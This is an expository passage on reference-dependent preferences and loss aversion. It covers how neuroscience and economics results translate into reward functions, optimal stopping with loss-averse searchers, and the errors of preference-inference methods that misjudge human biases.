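Work by Schultz suggested that dopamine neurons follow a more elaborate version of this pattern, in which the error also reflects changes in expected future reward. This is good evidence that the brain signals changes, but it doesn't show that the brain keeps no record of levels. Calculating an error of −4 requires both the 6 she received and the 10 she expected. But the brain may encode the reward itself relative to something else, so the 6 isn't necessarily an absolute measure of her living standard.

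A person may also keep more than one expectation. Hunter and Gershman, in *Reference-dependent preferences arise from structure learning*, argue that people sort outcomes into separate contexts and use the expected outcome in each context as its reference point. In their experiments, a dramatic change in outcomes could lead people to form a new reference point, which affected the risks they took. When the change was gradual, they kept updating the old one. A model with a single learning rate would not capture this difference.

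Beggs shows how learning from prediction errors can itself produce reference-dependent preferences. The change needed is small. The learner reacts more strongly when a reward falls short of its prediction than when a reward exceeds it. Beggs reports that Niv and colleagues (2012) found some evidence from brain scans for such a rule. If shortfalls count 2.25 times as much, a learner facing an even chance of $0 or $100 doesn't settle on the average of $50. Its prediction W stops drifting when the pull in each direction is equal:

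100 − W = 2.25 × W.

This gives W ≈ 31, so a learner that ranks options by such predictions will take a sure $40 over the gamble. But if an option always pays $40, the prediction settles at exactly $40, however heavily shortfalls count. The extra weight on losses has no effect when nothing is uncertain, as with the well-informed shopper in the previous section.

Beggs extends the result to decisions with lasting consequences. The learner's values settle into a form that economists already use, in which a state's value is its immediate reward plus a value for the future, reduced for risk. The action that leads to the highest value is always the one with the greatest expected gain over a reference point, the learned value of the present state, so choices alone cannot show whether such a learner is pursuing valuable states or gains. The proof assumes a stable environment and a learning rate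 that shrinks over time. It concerns a learning rule and does not establish that people learn this way.

### Why a learner might respond to changes

If states are what matter, it may seem odd for a brain to respond to changes at all. One explanation is that this helps with learning. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), tested the idea with simulated agents, programs that learned by trial and error to find food in a small maze. Food gave a reward of 1, poison gave −1 and other squares gave nothing. Each agent learned from a "subjective" reward that could combine three parts:

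w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the actual reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of what its action will bring, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The weights determine how much the agent learns from the reward, from beating its expectations and from beating its aspiration. The researchers searched for the settings that earned the most actual reward and compared the best agents of each type. The table shows their average totals in a 7-by-7 maze.

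| Task | Reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in place and the agent may remain there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each visit to the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

An aspiration level helps because it makes an empty square count as a disappointment. With ρ at 0.95, an agent that visits an empty square receives −0.95, so it comes to prefer squares it has not yet tried, whose estimated value is still zero. An agent that learns from actual reward alone has no reason to prefer a new square to one it found empty, so it wanders until it finds the food by chance.

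Comparisons also make it easier to abandon a place that no longer has food. In a simplified version of the task, repeated visits to the food would eventually raise its estimated value to 100 for the agent that learned only from reward, to 5 for the agent with an aspiration level, and to about 1 for the agent with both an aspiration level and expectations. When the food moved, the first agent kept returning to the empty square because its estimate took so long to fall.

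Comparisons did not always help. In a larger maze where food was harder to reach, agents with only an aspiration level sometimes learned to avoid the food, because eating returned them to squares they had come to associate with disappointment. They earned 103 on average, while agents that also considered expectations earned 130. In another task, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with almost identical payoffs. Agents with and without aspirations both earned about 4,790, but those with aspirations received less subjective reward.

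Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a rough stand-in for the agent's happiness. When payoffs kept changing, the best agent raised its aspiration at every step and earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for one that learned only from reward. Its simulated happiness kept falling as its aspiration rose. They relate this to people who gain more without becoming more satisfied, but note that their definition of happiness is very simple. The decline follows partly from that definition, since subtracting a higher aspiration from every reward lowers the total unless the rewards rise enough to make up for it.

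The simulations offer a plausible reason why evolution might favour reference dependence, but the advantage depends on the learner being simple. In a task with ten options whose payoffs were stable and more varied, a standard method that tracks its own uncertainty earned more than any agent with aspirations. The agents with aspirations also had an extra setting for the researchers to tune. Every agent received the actual reward r as an input, so the simulations assume a measure of level and cannot be evidence that the brain lacks one. In a task that never ends, subtracting a fixed aspiration from each reward lowers the total for every plan by the same amount, so it changes how quickly the agent finds the best plan but not which plan is best.

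### Values that depend on need and context

Some shifts in value have nothing to do with expectations. Juechems and Summerfield propose in *Where does value come from?* that the brain represents the body's current state and a desired state, or setpoint, for several needs at once. A reward is whatever brings the two states closer together. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. Its straight-line distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. One unit of water reduces that distance by 0.93, and one unit of food by only 0.16. Once the animal is 1 unit short of each, another unit of water reduces the distance by only 0.41.

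The reward is a change, but its size depends on the animal's levels of food and water. One fixed function could account for the animal's choices if the description of its state included thirst. An observer who ignored thirst would think the animal's taste for water had shifted. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also form setpoints for things such as financial stability and professional status. This is more speculative, because someone may raise her income target as soon as she reaches it, whereas her need for water does not rise each time she drinks.

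Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses a related idea to define the human values an AI should learn. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward a learner can expect from then on, given how it behaves. Sotala proposes that the brain learns such values and stores them at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept. For example, a person attacked in a particular street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there. On this account, human values are concepts that have acquired such feelings through their connection with past rewards, and people come to care about some of them for their own sake.

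The feelings depend on context. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they start to want it when they are short of salt, even before tasting it in that condition. A system that recorded one fixed value for salt would be wrong about either the deprived rats or the others. According to Sotala, a value learner should first find out what a person experiences as rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use this map to rank possible outcomes. If it is unsure about an outcome, it could predict how rewarding she would find life in those circumstances and how she would then come to value them. It would also check its plans against her values, so that it doesn't just alter her brain to increase her reward.

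This proposal captures more than a list of choices would, but it leaves open which context should count. Someone with a living standard of 10 may dread a fall to 6, while someone at 3 may long for a rise to 6. A system could map both feelings accurately without learning how good it is to live at 6. The learned values may also be mistaken, because they depend on the person's experience and on how she expects to behave. Sotala acknowledges that people's values can conflict, that the order in which people think through these conflicts may affect the outcome, and that the brain may have several learning systems. He also says the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

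### Whether there is a level utility to find

Hayden and Niv describe two findings that would be better evidence that the brain encodes a level of value. If certain neurons encode value on a common scale, two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. The response should also stay the same when an experimenter makes an animal prefer a picture by showing it more often, without changing the reward. Hayden and Niv knew of no test of the first prediction when they wrote. They report that activity in areas associated with value does change when preferences change in ways like the second prediction describes, which counts against the idea that these areas encode only the worth of the reward.

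More fundamentally, researchers have no independent measure of value to compare with neural activity. They infer value from choices, so a neuron that appears to track value might instead track preference, attention or the coming action. Even a perfect match between firing rates and choices would not show which. Hayden and Niv also draw on the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, who proposed that people often construct a preference when asked for it instead of looking up a stored value. This would explain why people give different answers when asked about the same thing in different ways.

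Level utility does not have to be a quantity stored in the brain, however. A person can compare living at a steady 10 with living at a steady 6, assuming she has long been used to each. In the running example, the gain–loss term is then zero on both sides, so her answer depends only on level utility. If she answers many such questions consistently, a system has grounds to attribute a level utility to her, even if every neuron involved responds only to differences. If her answers shift with the wording or her present circumstances, the system cannot correct them against a value measured in her brain, and it has to decide which answers to trust.

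## Writing reference-dependent preferences as a reward function

Suppose a designer already knows how the person in the running example values her living standard, including gains and losses. To have a planning system act on those values, the designer has to turn them into a reward function. How well this works depends on what the system tracks.

### Why the current level is not enough

A reward R that depends only on her current level assigns the same value to a living standard of 10 whether she rose or fell to it. No choice of R can therefore capture her preferences over two-period plans. Starting from 10, a period at 10 followed by one at 12 gives her 10 + 14 = 24, while the reverse order gives her 14 + 5.5 = 19.5. A reward on levels alone adds R(10) and R(12) in both cases, so it ranks the two plans equally.

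A reward on levels cannot reproduce her preferences even if the future is discounted. If the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, she still prefers 10 followed by 12 to 12 followed by 10, by 22.6 to 18.95. Because the first period counts more, a reward on levels can match this preference only if R(10) is higher than R(12). But she also prefers two periods at 12 to two periods at 10, which requires R(12) to be higher.

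### What the system has to remember

The designer can fix this by making the reward depend on more than the current level. The table lists the options from least to most demanding, with the number of states the system must distinguish if there are 20 possible living standards and, for the second option, 20 possible reference points.

| What the system tracks | States | Reference points it can handle | What the designer must know, besides her weights on gains and losses |
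|---|---|---|---|
| Her level, with a reward on each change | 20 | Last period's level | How long a period is |
| Her level and r | 400 | A goal, a norm, the best option so far, a gradually adjusting average | Where r starts and what moves it |
| Her last four levels | 160,000 | A plain average over four periods | The length of the window and her levels before the system started |
| Her level and her beliefs | No fixed limit | Expectations | What she expected, and when |

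The first option rewards the step from an old level x to a new level x′. The reward is x′ + (x′ − x) for a rise and x′ + 2.25(x′ − x) for a fall. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines reward functions as depending on the state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. By that definition this is still an ordinary reward function, so standard planning methods work unchanged.

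A reward on transitions can understate a loss if each period is shorter than the time a person takes to get used to a change. Suppose the system plans month by month, but the person takes a year to adapt. After a fall from 10 to 6, the reward on transitions subtracts 9 points once. If her reference point stays at 10 for twelve months, she loses 9 points each month, or 108 in all.

Adding r to the state solves this problem, provided the designer knows how r moves. A gradually adjusting average needs only one extra number, because r moves a fixed fraction a of the way towards her current level each period, like the learned predictions in the previous section. A plain average over four periods needs more numbers, because the state has to record which old level drops out next. The number of possible histories multiplies with every period added to the window, which is one reason Abel and colleagues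 doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a general method for deciding how much history to keep. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same situation and the person would rank all later plans the same way after either of them. If her reference point is last period's level, all histories that end at 10 can share a state. If it is her average over the last four periods, histories that end at 10 generally need separate states unless the three levels before that also match. The method always works in principle, but Pitis notes that it can produce uncountably many states even when the original description had only a few.

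Expectations are harder to include in a reward function because the record of what happened may not show them. Suppose two women both live at 10, but one was certain of this and the other had expected an even chance of 5 or 15. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula gives the second woman a gain–loss term of −3.125, so her total is 6.875, compared with 10 for the first woman. Pitis raises a related problem with ranking bare records of states and actions, because it is unclear whether to judge a record by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis therefore ranks plans from a given starting state, so that all the possible outcomes count.

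If the woman knows the system's plan, the plan also shapes her expectations and therefore the reward. The designer then has to look for a personal equilibrium, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, instead of writing down the reward first and computing the best plan afterwards.

### When the gain–loss term changes nothing

Before doing any of this, the designer should check whether the gain–loss term affects the choice of plan. It often doesn't if gains and losses have equal weight.

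Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t periods ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now. Let x₀ be her present level and let L be the discounted sum of her future levels, γx₁ + γ²x₂ + γ³x₃ and so on, which we assume to be finite. If her reference point is always last period's level, the gain–loss terms add up to

γ(x₁ − x₀) + γ²(x₂ − x₁) + γ³(x₃ − x₂) + …

Every future level appears twice in this sum. For example, x₁ counts +γ when she reaches it and −γ² one period later, when it has become her reference point. What remains is γ(1 − γ)x₁, which is 1 − γ times its contribution to L. The present level appears only as a reference point. So the sum over t ≥ 1 of γ^t(x_t − x_{t−1}) equals

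(1 − γ)L − γx₀.

No plan can change x₀, so the gain–loss terms rank plans in the same order as L. Adding them to level utility gives (2 − γ)L − γx₀, which is 1.1L − 0.9x₀ when γ is 0.9. If she stays at 10 for good, L is 90 and the total is 90. If she moves to 12 for good, L is 108 and the total is 109.8. The gain–loss terms therefore raise the advantage of moving by 1.8, from 18 to 19.8. They add proportionally less when the planner is more patient, because 1 − γ shrinks towards zero.

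Slower adaptation doesn't change this conclusion. If r moves a fraction a of the way towards her level each period, the factor 1 − γ becomes (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γa). With γ at 0.9 and a at 0.25, the gain–loss terms add about 31 percent of L instead of 10 percent, minus a constant that depends on where r starts. Using any fixed weighted average of past levels as the reference point has a similar effect, and using a fixed goal only subtracts a constant. So with equal weights, the designer doesn't need the 400 states or the 160,000.

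The rescaling is harmless only if level utility is linear in x, or if gains and losses are differences in level utility, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. If level utility were √x but she felt gains and losses in units of x, each period would in effect contribute √x + (1 − γ)x. A reward on levels could still express this, but it would favour high levels more than √x does, and the system might take risks that level utility alone would not justify. Rescaling also matters if the reward includes anything besides her living standard. A system that weighs her interests against its running costs, or against another person's interests, will give hers 10 percent more weight if it uses 1.1L instead of L.

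Computer scientists know a close relative of this result from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a system learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best plan unchanged if it has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any function that gives a number to each state. If the potential is the living standard itself, the extra reward is γx′ − x. The equal-weight gain–loss term is x′ − x, which is larger by (1 − γ)x′. The shaping part adds up to −γx₀ whatever the plan, and the remaining part is the rescaling. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, no other kind of change is safe in every environment, according to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

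The result also depends on there being no final period. If the system stops counting after period T, the last level never becomes a reference point, so the gain from reaching it is never offset. Without discounting, the gain–loss terms add up to x_T − x₀, and the last level counts twice. Suppose she starts at 10 and the system plans for two periods. If the first plan takes her to 14 and then back to 10, and the second keeps her at 10 and then takes her to 13, their levels sum to 24 and 23. The gain–loss terms add nothing to the first plan and 3 to the second, so the system prefers the second, with a total of 26 against 24. This preference for a high ending could be genuine if the episode ends there, but it is a mistake in the reward function if she goes on living after the system stops counting.

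### What loss aversion adds

With loss aversion, equal rises and falls no longer cancel. A fall of 1 now subtracts 2.25, which is 1.25 more than under equal weights. Her total is therefore the equal-weight total minus 1.25 for every unit of every fall in her living standard. This extra subtraction applies to any rise that she later loses, but not to rises she keeps.

Suppose she starts at 10, goes up to 12 for one period and returns to 10. The levels alone add up to 22 over the two periods, compared with 20 if she stays at 10. The gain adds 2 and the loss subtracts 4.5, so her total is 22 + 2 − 4.5 = 19.5. Staying at 10 is better by half a point, even though she is never below 10 on either path. Her total depends on the path, not just on which levels it contains or where it ends.

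No potential function can reproduce this. Without discounting, rewards of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s) sum to zero on any round trip, whereas the rewards on her trip from 10 to 12 and back sum to −2.5. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. Such a reward is a mistake if the designer only wants to speed up learning, but here it may reflect what the person cares about.

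With this reward function, whether a temporary improvement makes her better off depends on how long it lasts. If her living standard rises by d for n periods and then falls back, she receives nd from the higher level, d from the gain and −2.25d from the loss. The total is (n − 1.25)d, so an improvement that lasts one period makes her worse off and one that lasts two makes her better off. A system with this reward function would turn down a one-period improvement on her behalf. It would also keep her at 10 forever rather than have her alternate between 12 and 10. Alternating gives an average level of 11, but the gain and loss in each two-period cycle together subtract 2.5 points, so she averages 9.75 per period.

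These refusals depend on the values of λ and γ. The one-period improvement is worth taking if λ is below 2, as the average estimates were in both experiments by Campos-Mercade and colleagues. It is also worth taking at λ = 2.25 if γ is below about 0.89, because the loss comes a period later than the gain. If a person's λ is 0.5, she gives gains more weight than losses, and the extra penalty for a fall becomes a bonus of 0.5 per unit. Alternating between 10 and 12 would then average 11.5, and the system would choose it over a steady 11. A system built with the wrong λ could therefore make someone's life needlessly unstable, or refuse her small pleasures because they will end.

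### Searching when every rejected option raises the standard

Loss aversion also changes how a person should search for a house or a job. Kleinberg, Kleinberg and Oren (2020), in *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents*, studied searches in which options arrive one at a time and the searcher must either accept each one or give it up for good. If she rejects all the others, she has to take the last. Her reference point is the best option she has seen so far, as laboratory experiments by Schunk and Winter suggest. An option worth u gives her u if it is at least as good as the best earlier option v, and otherwise

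u − b(v − u).

The penalty b appears as λ in the paper, but it differs from the λ in the running example. Losses weigh 1 + b times as much as gains, so b = 0 means no loss aversion and b = 1.25 corresponds to a ratio of 2.25. The searcher knows the probabilities of future outcomes and foresees how her losses will feel.

Planning this search requires a state that contains the best value so far and the number of options already seen. The planner works backwards from the last option, calculating at each point whether accepting or continuing gives the higher expected utility. The lowest acceptable offer would normally depend only on which options are still to come, but with loss aversion it also depends on what she has already turned down.

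Suppose she has an offer of $48, and her only other option has a 10 percent chance of being worth $1,000 and is otherwise worthless. Waiting would bring her $100 on average. But with b at 1.25, she has a 90 percent chance of ending up with nothing and feeling the loss of the $48, which lowers her expected utility from waiting to 100 − 0.9 × 1.25 × 48 = 46. That is less than 48, so she takes the offer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a more loss-averse searcher never stops later than a less loss-averse one facing the same options.

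They also prove that, on average, the option she accepts is worth at least 1/(1 + b) of what a searcher without loss aversion would obtain, and at least 1/(2 + b) of the best option in hindsight. At b = 1.25, these bounds are 44 percent and 31 percent, and some searches come arbitrarily close to them. If the options arrive in random order, very loss-averse searchers do much better relative to the best option in hindsight, and the gap grows only with the logarithm of b.

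Extra options can hurt her if they come at the start of a search, though never if they come at the end. If nobody had offered her the $48, she would have taken the uncertain option and received $100 on average, with nothing to regret. The early offer lowers both her utility and the average value of what she gets. An assistant that tries to help by showing her more houses early on may therefore leave her worse off, even if she could have accepted any of them.

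A higher reference point can also improve what she obtains while making her feel worse. In another of their examples, the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 3 or 0 with equal probability. With a reference point of 0 and b at 1.25, she takes the 1. With a reference point of 2, she counts the first option as a loss, so she waits for the second and gets 1.5 on average. But her expected utility falls from 1 to 0.25. A designer who measures success by what she ends up with and one who measures it by her total utility would disagree about which situation is better.

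The problem is worse when options have several features. In *Optimal Stopping with Multi-Dimensional Comparative Loss Aversion* (Cai, Gardner and Weinberg, 2023), the searcher compares each option with an imaginary one that combines the best features she has seen, such as the location of one house and the space of another. If losses weigh 1 + b times as much as gains and options have k features, she can secure at least (1 − b(k − 1))/(1 + b) of what a searcher without loss aversion would obtain, as long as b(k − 1) is below 1. When losses weigh 1.6 times as much as gains, she is guaranteed 25 percent with two features, but has no guarantee with three.

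Their example uses two features and b = 2. The options are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 4) and so on, doubling with each pair. If she takes (4, 0), she compares it with (4, 2), so she loses 2 on the second feature and her utility is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. The first option gives her 1, and every later one gives her 0 or less. With ten options, a searcher without loss aversion would get 16. Stopping at the first option is best for her even if she knows the whole list in advance, because in this model she regrets only options that have already appeared. If knowing about later options also raised her reference point, stopping early would not protect her.

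A system may also have to learn the probabilities as it goes. Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2026), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, study a system that repeats the same search many times. Some learning methods act on optimistic guesses about the options, which works if better options can never make the best plan worse. Loss aversion violates this condition. Suppose the first offer is worthless and the second pays $100 with probability one half, so waiting is worth $50. If the first offer rises to $20, waiting is still her best choice at b = 1.25, but it is worth only $37.50.

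Harada and colleagues make an optimistic guess at each decision instead of about each option. Their method works backwards through the search, using the most favourable probabilities still consistent with the data at each step. Its total shortfall compared with the best plan grows roughly with the square root of the number of searches, so the average shortfall per search shrinks towards zero. Stronger loss aversion makes the problem harder, and the bound on the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of 1 + b. The method takes b and the rule for the reference point as given.

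### What rewards on states cannot express

Abel and colleagues asked more generally which tasks a reward function can convey. They proved that some tasks have no suitable reward function, even if rewards can depend on transitions between states. One such task is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward function makes the four straight-line policies better than all the others.

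A similar case with two jobs shows why. Suppose a system picks job A or job B for someone in each of two years, and she is happy with either as long as she doesn't have to switch. The state records only the year. AA (job A in both years) and BB can both be the best plans only if their total rewards are equal. But AB and BA together contain the same four rewards as AA and BB, so at least one of the switching plans must score at least as high as AA and BB. If the state also records her current job, the designer can subtract a penalty when she switches.

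The limits that Abel and colleagues found therefore apply to a particular description of the state, a point that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also makes. For a small problem, a designer can check whether a description is rich enough by using Abel and colleagues' method, which takes a list of acceptable policies and either finds a reward that makes them better than all others or reports that none exists. They tried it on randomly chosen lists in environments with few states and actions, and in nearly every setting some of the lists had no suitable reward. They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A reward function that represents a person well in one environment may therefore fail in another.

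Using several reward functions avoids some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state), some combination of rewards can single out that set. A designer could, for example, keep level utility and losses as separate numbers with separate requirements. The proof doesn't include a method for testing whether a given number of rewards is enough.

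Another approach derives the form of the reward from axioms about preferences. Pitis uses seven axioms for choices over time to derive a reward and a discount factor that may vary with the state and the action. Pitis also assumes that a person's ranking of plans depends only on the current state, not on how she got there. The running example satisfies this assumption once the state includes whatever determines r.

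Expectations cause a deeper problem because preferences that depend on them can violate the independence axiom. This axiom requires that if she prefers one prospect to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Since she prefers living at 15 to living at 5, she should also prefer a 10 percent chance of 15, with 5 otherwise, to a certain 5. Suppose she learns the odds early enough for them to become her reference point. If she gets 15, her total is 15 + 0.9 × 10 = 24, and if she gets 5, it is 5 − 0.1 × 22.5 = 2.75. The average is 4.875, so she would prefer the certain 5. If she had expected to stay at 5 and the chance came as a surprise, it would have been worth 7. A reward function that ignores her expectations gives the chance the same value in both cases.

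In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, another preprint without peer review, Charles-Cadogan (2026) weakens the independence axiom instead. The axiom has to hold only if mixing gambles leaves the reference point unchanged and turns no gain into a loss or loss into a gain. The reference point is the outcome that maximises a formula in which gains count in full and losses carry a penalty. One of the theory's six axioms is that this penalty shrinks as the outcomes spread further apart. A designer would still have to supply two utility functions, one for gains and one for losses, but the theory calculates the reference point and the loss weight from them. The axioms apply to one-off gambles over money, so a system that plans over time would also need a rule for how the reference point changes from one decision to the next.

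## Inferring a reward function from people who avoid losses

The person in the running example turns down a rise from 10 to 12 that lasts only one period, because going back to 10 would hurt her more than the rise would please her. Suppose a system observes this refusal and assumes that only levels matter to her. On that assumption, accepting is worth R(12) + R(10) to her and declining is worth R(10) + R(10), so the system concludes that 12 is no better than 10. When it later has a chance to raise her living standard to 12 permanently, it does nothing. Over two periods, the permanent rise would be worth 26 to her, while staying at 10 is worth 20.

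Allowing for occasional mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Most learning systems assume noisy rationality, meaning that a person usually picks the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value. If her chance of accepting is σ(value of accepting − value of declining), with the same logistic function σ as in the Bradley–Terry model, she accepts the one-period rise about 38 percent of the time. A levels-only learner trained on thousands of these choices would estimate R(12) − R(10) as −0.5, and more data would only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate. It would predict that she accepts the permanent rise 27 percent of the time, but she would actually accept it more than 99 percent of the time.

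If the learner's data contain equal numbers of both kinds of choice, the best-fitting difference is about +0.8. This has the right sign, but the learner then wrongly predicts that she will accept about 70 percent of one-period rises.

### Modelling the bias along with the preference

An alternative is to infer both what a person wants and how she chooses. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people who give in to temptation. Their program simulates the choices of a person with given utilities, beliefs and noise. It also includes hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so that more distant rewards count for less. For each of many combinations of these settings, the algorithm calculates how probable the observed choices would be and updates the combination's probability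 accordingly.

In the main example, a person walks through a small town three times. She eats at a doughnut shop twice, and once she takes a long detour around it to a vegetarian café. A learner that ignores temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The joint model gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same three walks, 54 percent also thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this is hard to distinguish from an even split.

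The method could handle loss aversion if the program included a gain–loss term, but Evans and colleagues did not test this. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built in a reference point. Their simulated agents learn by trial and error, passing each prediction error through a curve like the one in prospect theory before updating their estimates. Outcomes that fall short of what the agent has learned to expect can therefore count for more than those that exceed it, as in Beggs's model. To recover the curve, the algorithm starts with a guess, calculates how an agent with that curve would behave, and adjusts the curve until the predicted actions match the recorded ones. The original prospect-theory curve can be infinitely steep at the reference point, which disrupts these calculations, so Ratliff and Mazumdar also used a slightly smoothed version.

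They tested it on agents moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Given 1,000 recorded journeys, the smoothed version reproduced the agents' action probabilities to within about one percentage point on average. In another test, they gave the algorithm 10,000 journeys by a loss-averse agent but had it fit an exponential curve with no kink. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the correct type of curve, but the fitted model still predicted the agent's most likely path. Predicting an agent's main behaviour well is therefore weak evidence that a model represents losses correctly.

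A second test used prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company in Washington, D.C., but the passengers who chose whether to ride or wait were again simulated. Both tests gave the algorithm the rewards and fixed the reference point in advance, so it had to infer only how the agent reacted to the rewards. A system helping the person in the running example would have to infer the rewards, the reference point and the person's reactions at once.

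Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested prospect theory with real people in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. They gave robots a model of their human partners based on the theory, including its rule for how people distort probabilities. In studies of driving and of stacking cups with a robot arm, this model predicted risky choices better than noisy rationality did, and the collaboration became safer and more efficient.

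It isn't clear that loss aversion is responsible. In the paper's opening example, people tend to choose a certain $100 over an 80 percent chance of $130. Both prizes are gains, so loss aversion doesn't apply. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates, the value curve alone makes the options almost equal, at 57.5 for the sure sum and 58.0 for the gamble. Prospect theory predicts the cautious choice because people treat an 80 percent chance as if it were smaller.

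### Learning the bias from data

Each of these methods requires the researcher to decide in advance which bias a person might have. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the bias instead. They trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, the procedure that turns what she wants into what she does. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts the person's moves.

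In one version of the method, the network learns to reproduce the person's moves on 7,000 maps where the rewards are known. The researchers then freeze the network and adjust the rewards on 1,000 new maps until its predictions match her moves. The other version, which has no known rewards, first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. This version assumes that the person is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

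The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a system could obtain by acting on the inferred rewards. The naive planner does not foresee that it will give in to temptation. The average covers twelve simulated people with different biases and amounts of noise.

| Simulated person | Exact planner, near-optimal person assumed | Network, optimal person assumed | Network trained on known rewards | Network started from optimal planning |
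|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive about temptation | 96.1 | 86.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Noisily rational | 8.7 | 8.5 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Average of twelve | 71.9 | 67.0 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner helped on average, mostly because systems that assumed optimal choices did very badly with some of the people who made random slips. For people who made none, an exact planner with a somewhat wrong model usually did better than a network that had learned their bias, because the network planned only approximately. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to narrow this gap. The second version needed the assumption that people are reasonably competent, and obtained only 2.6 percent of the possible reward without it.

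None of the twelve simulated people was loss-averse. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which may not hold for loss aversion. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that people's λ for gambles was only weakly related to their λ for work.

### What a wrong model costs

A system that models a person's bias wrongly can do worse than one that learns nothing. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. When the learner assumed that a person with a systematic bias was merely noisy, it could assign the true reward function a lower probability than it did before seeing any behaviour. The levels-only learner in the running example has the same problem. If it initially thought 12 was equally likely to be better or worse than 10, the refusals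 would make it confident in the wrong answer.

Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed only noise. The running example shows when this can fail. Let v be the difference in level utility between 12 and 10, which is really 2, and suppose that gains and losses are differences in level utility. If v is positive, a one-period rise to 12 is worth v from the higher level, v from the gain at the start and −λv from the loss at the end, for a total of (2 − λ)v. If v is negative, the loss comes first and the gain second, and the total is λv. Her choices show that the total is −0.5.

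A learner that assumes λ = 2.25 finds two values that fit perfectly, v = 2 and v = −0.22. A sufficiently loss-averse person turns down a brief change whether it is for better or worse, so her refusal doesn't show which it was. A learner that assumes λ = 1.955, the average in the survey by Brown and colleagues, finds only one solution, about −0.26, because no positive v can explain why she usually refuses when λ is below 2. It wrongly infers that 12 is worse than 10, even though it assumes the right type of bias and a reasonable estimate of its strength.

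Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked more generally whether a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They proved that it can when actions can vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost as the model predicts but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible. However, they construct this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

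Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. Roughly, the condition requires that once an action becomes less attractive as the reward for something increases, further increases don't make it more attractive again. They consider this natural for many kinds of behaviour, and it held in most of the cases they simulated.

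The running example violates it. Declining the one-period change becomes less attractive as v rises from a negative number to zero, because the change does her less harm, but more attractive as v rises above zero, because she would have more to lose when the change ends. As a result, two values of v fit the same refusals, and the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that observes only brief changes.

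Hong and colleagues also collected data from 10 people playing a game in which they landed a spacecraft on a pad. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their flights. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more realistic, its estimate improved steadily, with no sign of a sudden large error. This is encouraging for improving models of people, but the learner was estimating one number whose true value the researchers could check, whereas nobody has an independent record of a person's level utility.

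Changes in behaviour over time are another source of error. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still learning how their environment worked. There were 25 possible reward functions, so each began with a probability of 4 percent. An inference method that assumed people's behaviour was already settled assigned the true reward function a probability barely above 4 percent after 181 recorded attempts. When the method allowed for learning but got the details wrong, it often assigned the true reward function 20 percent or more.

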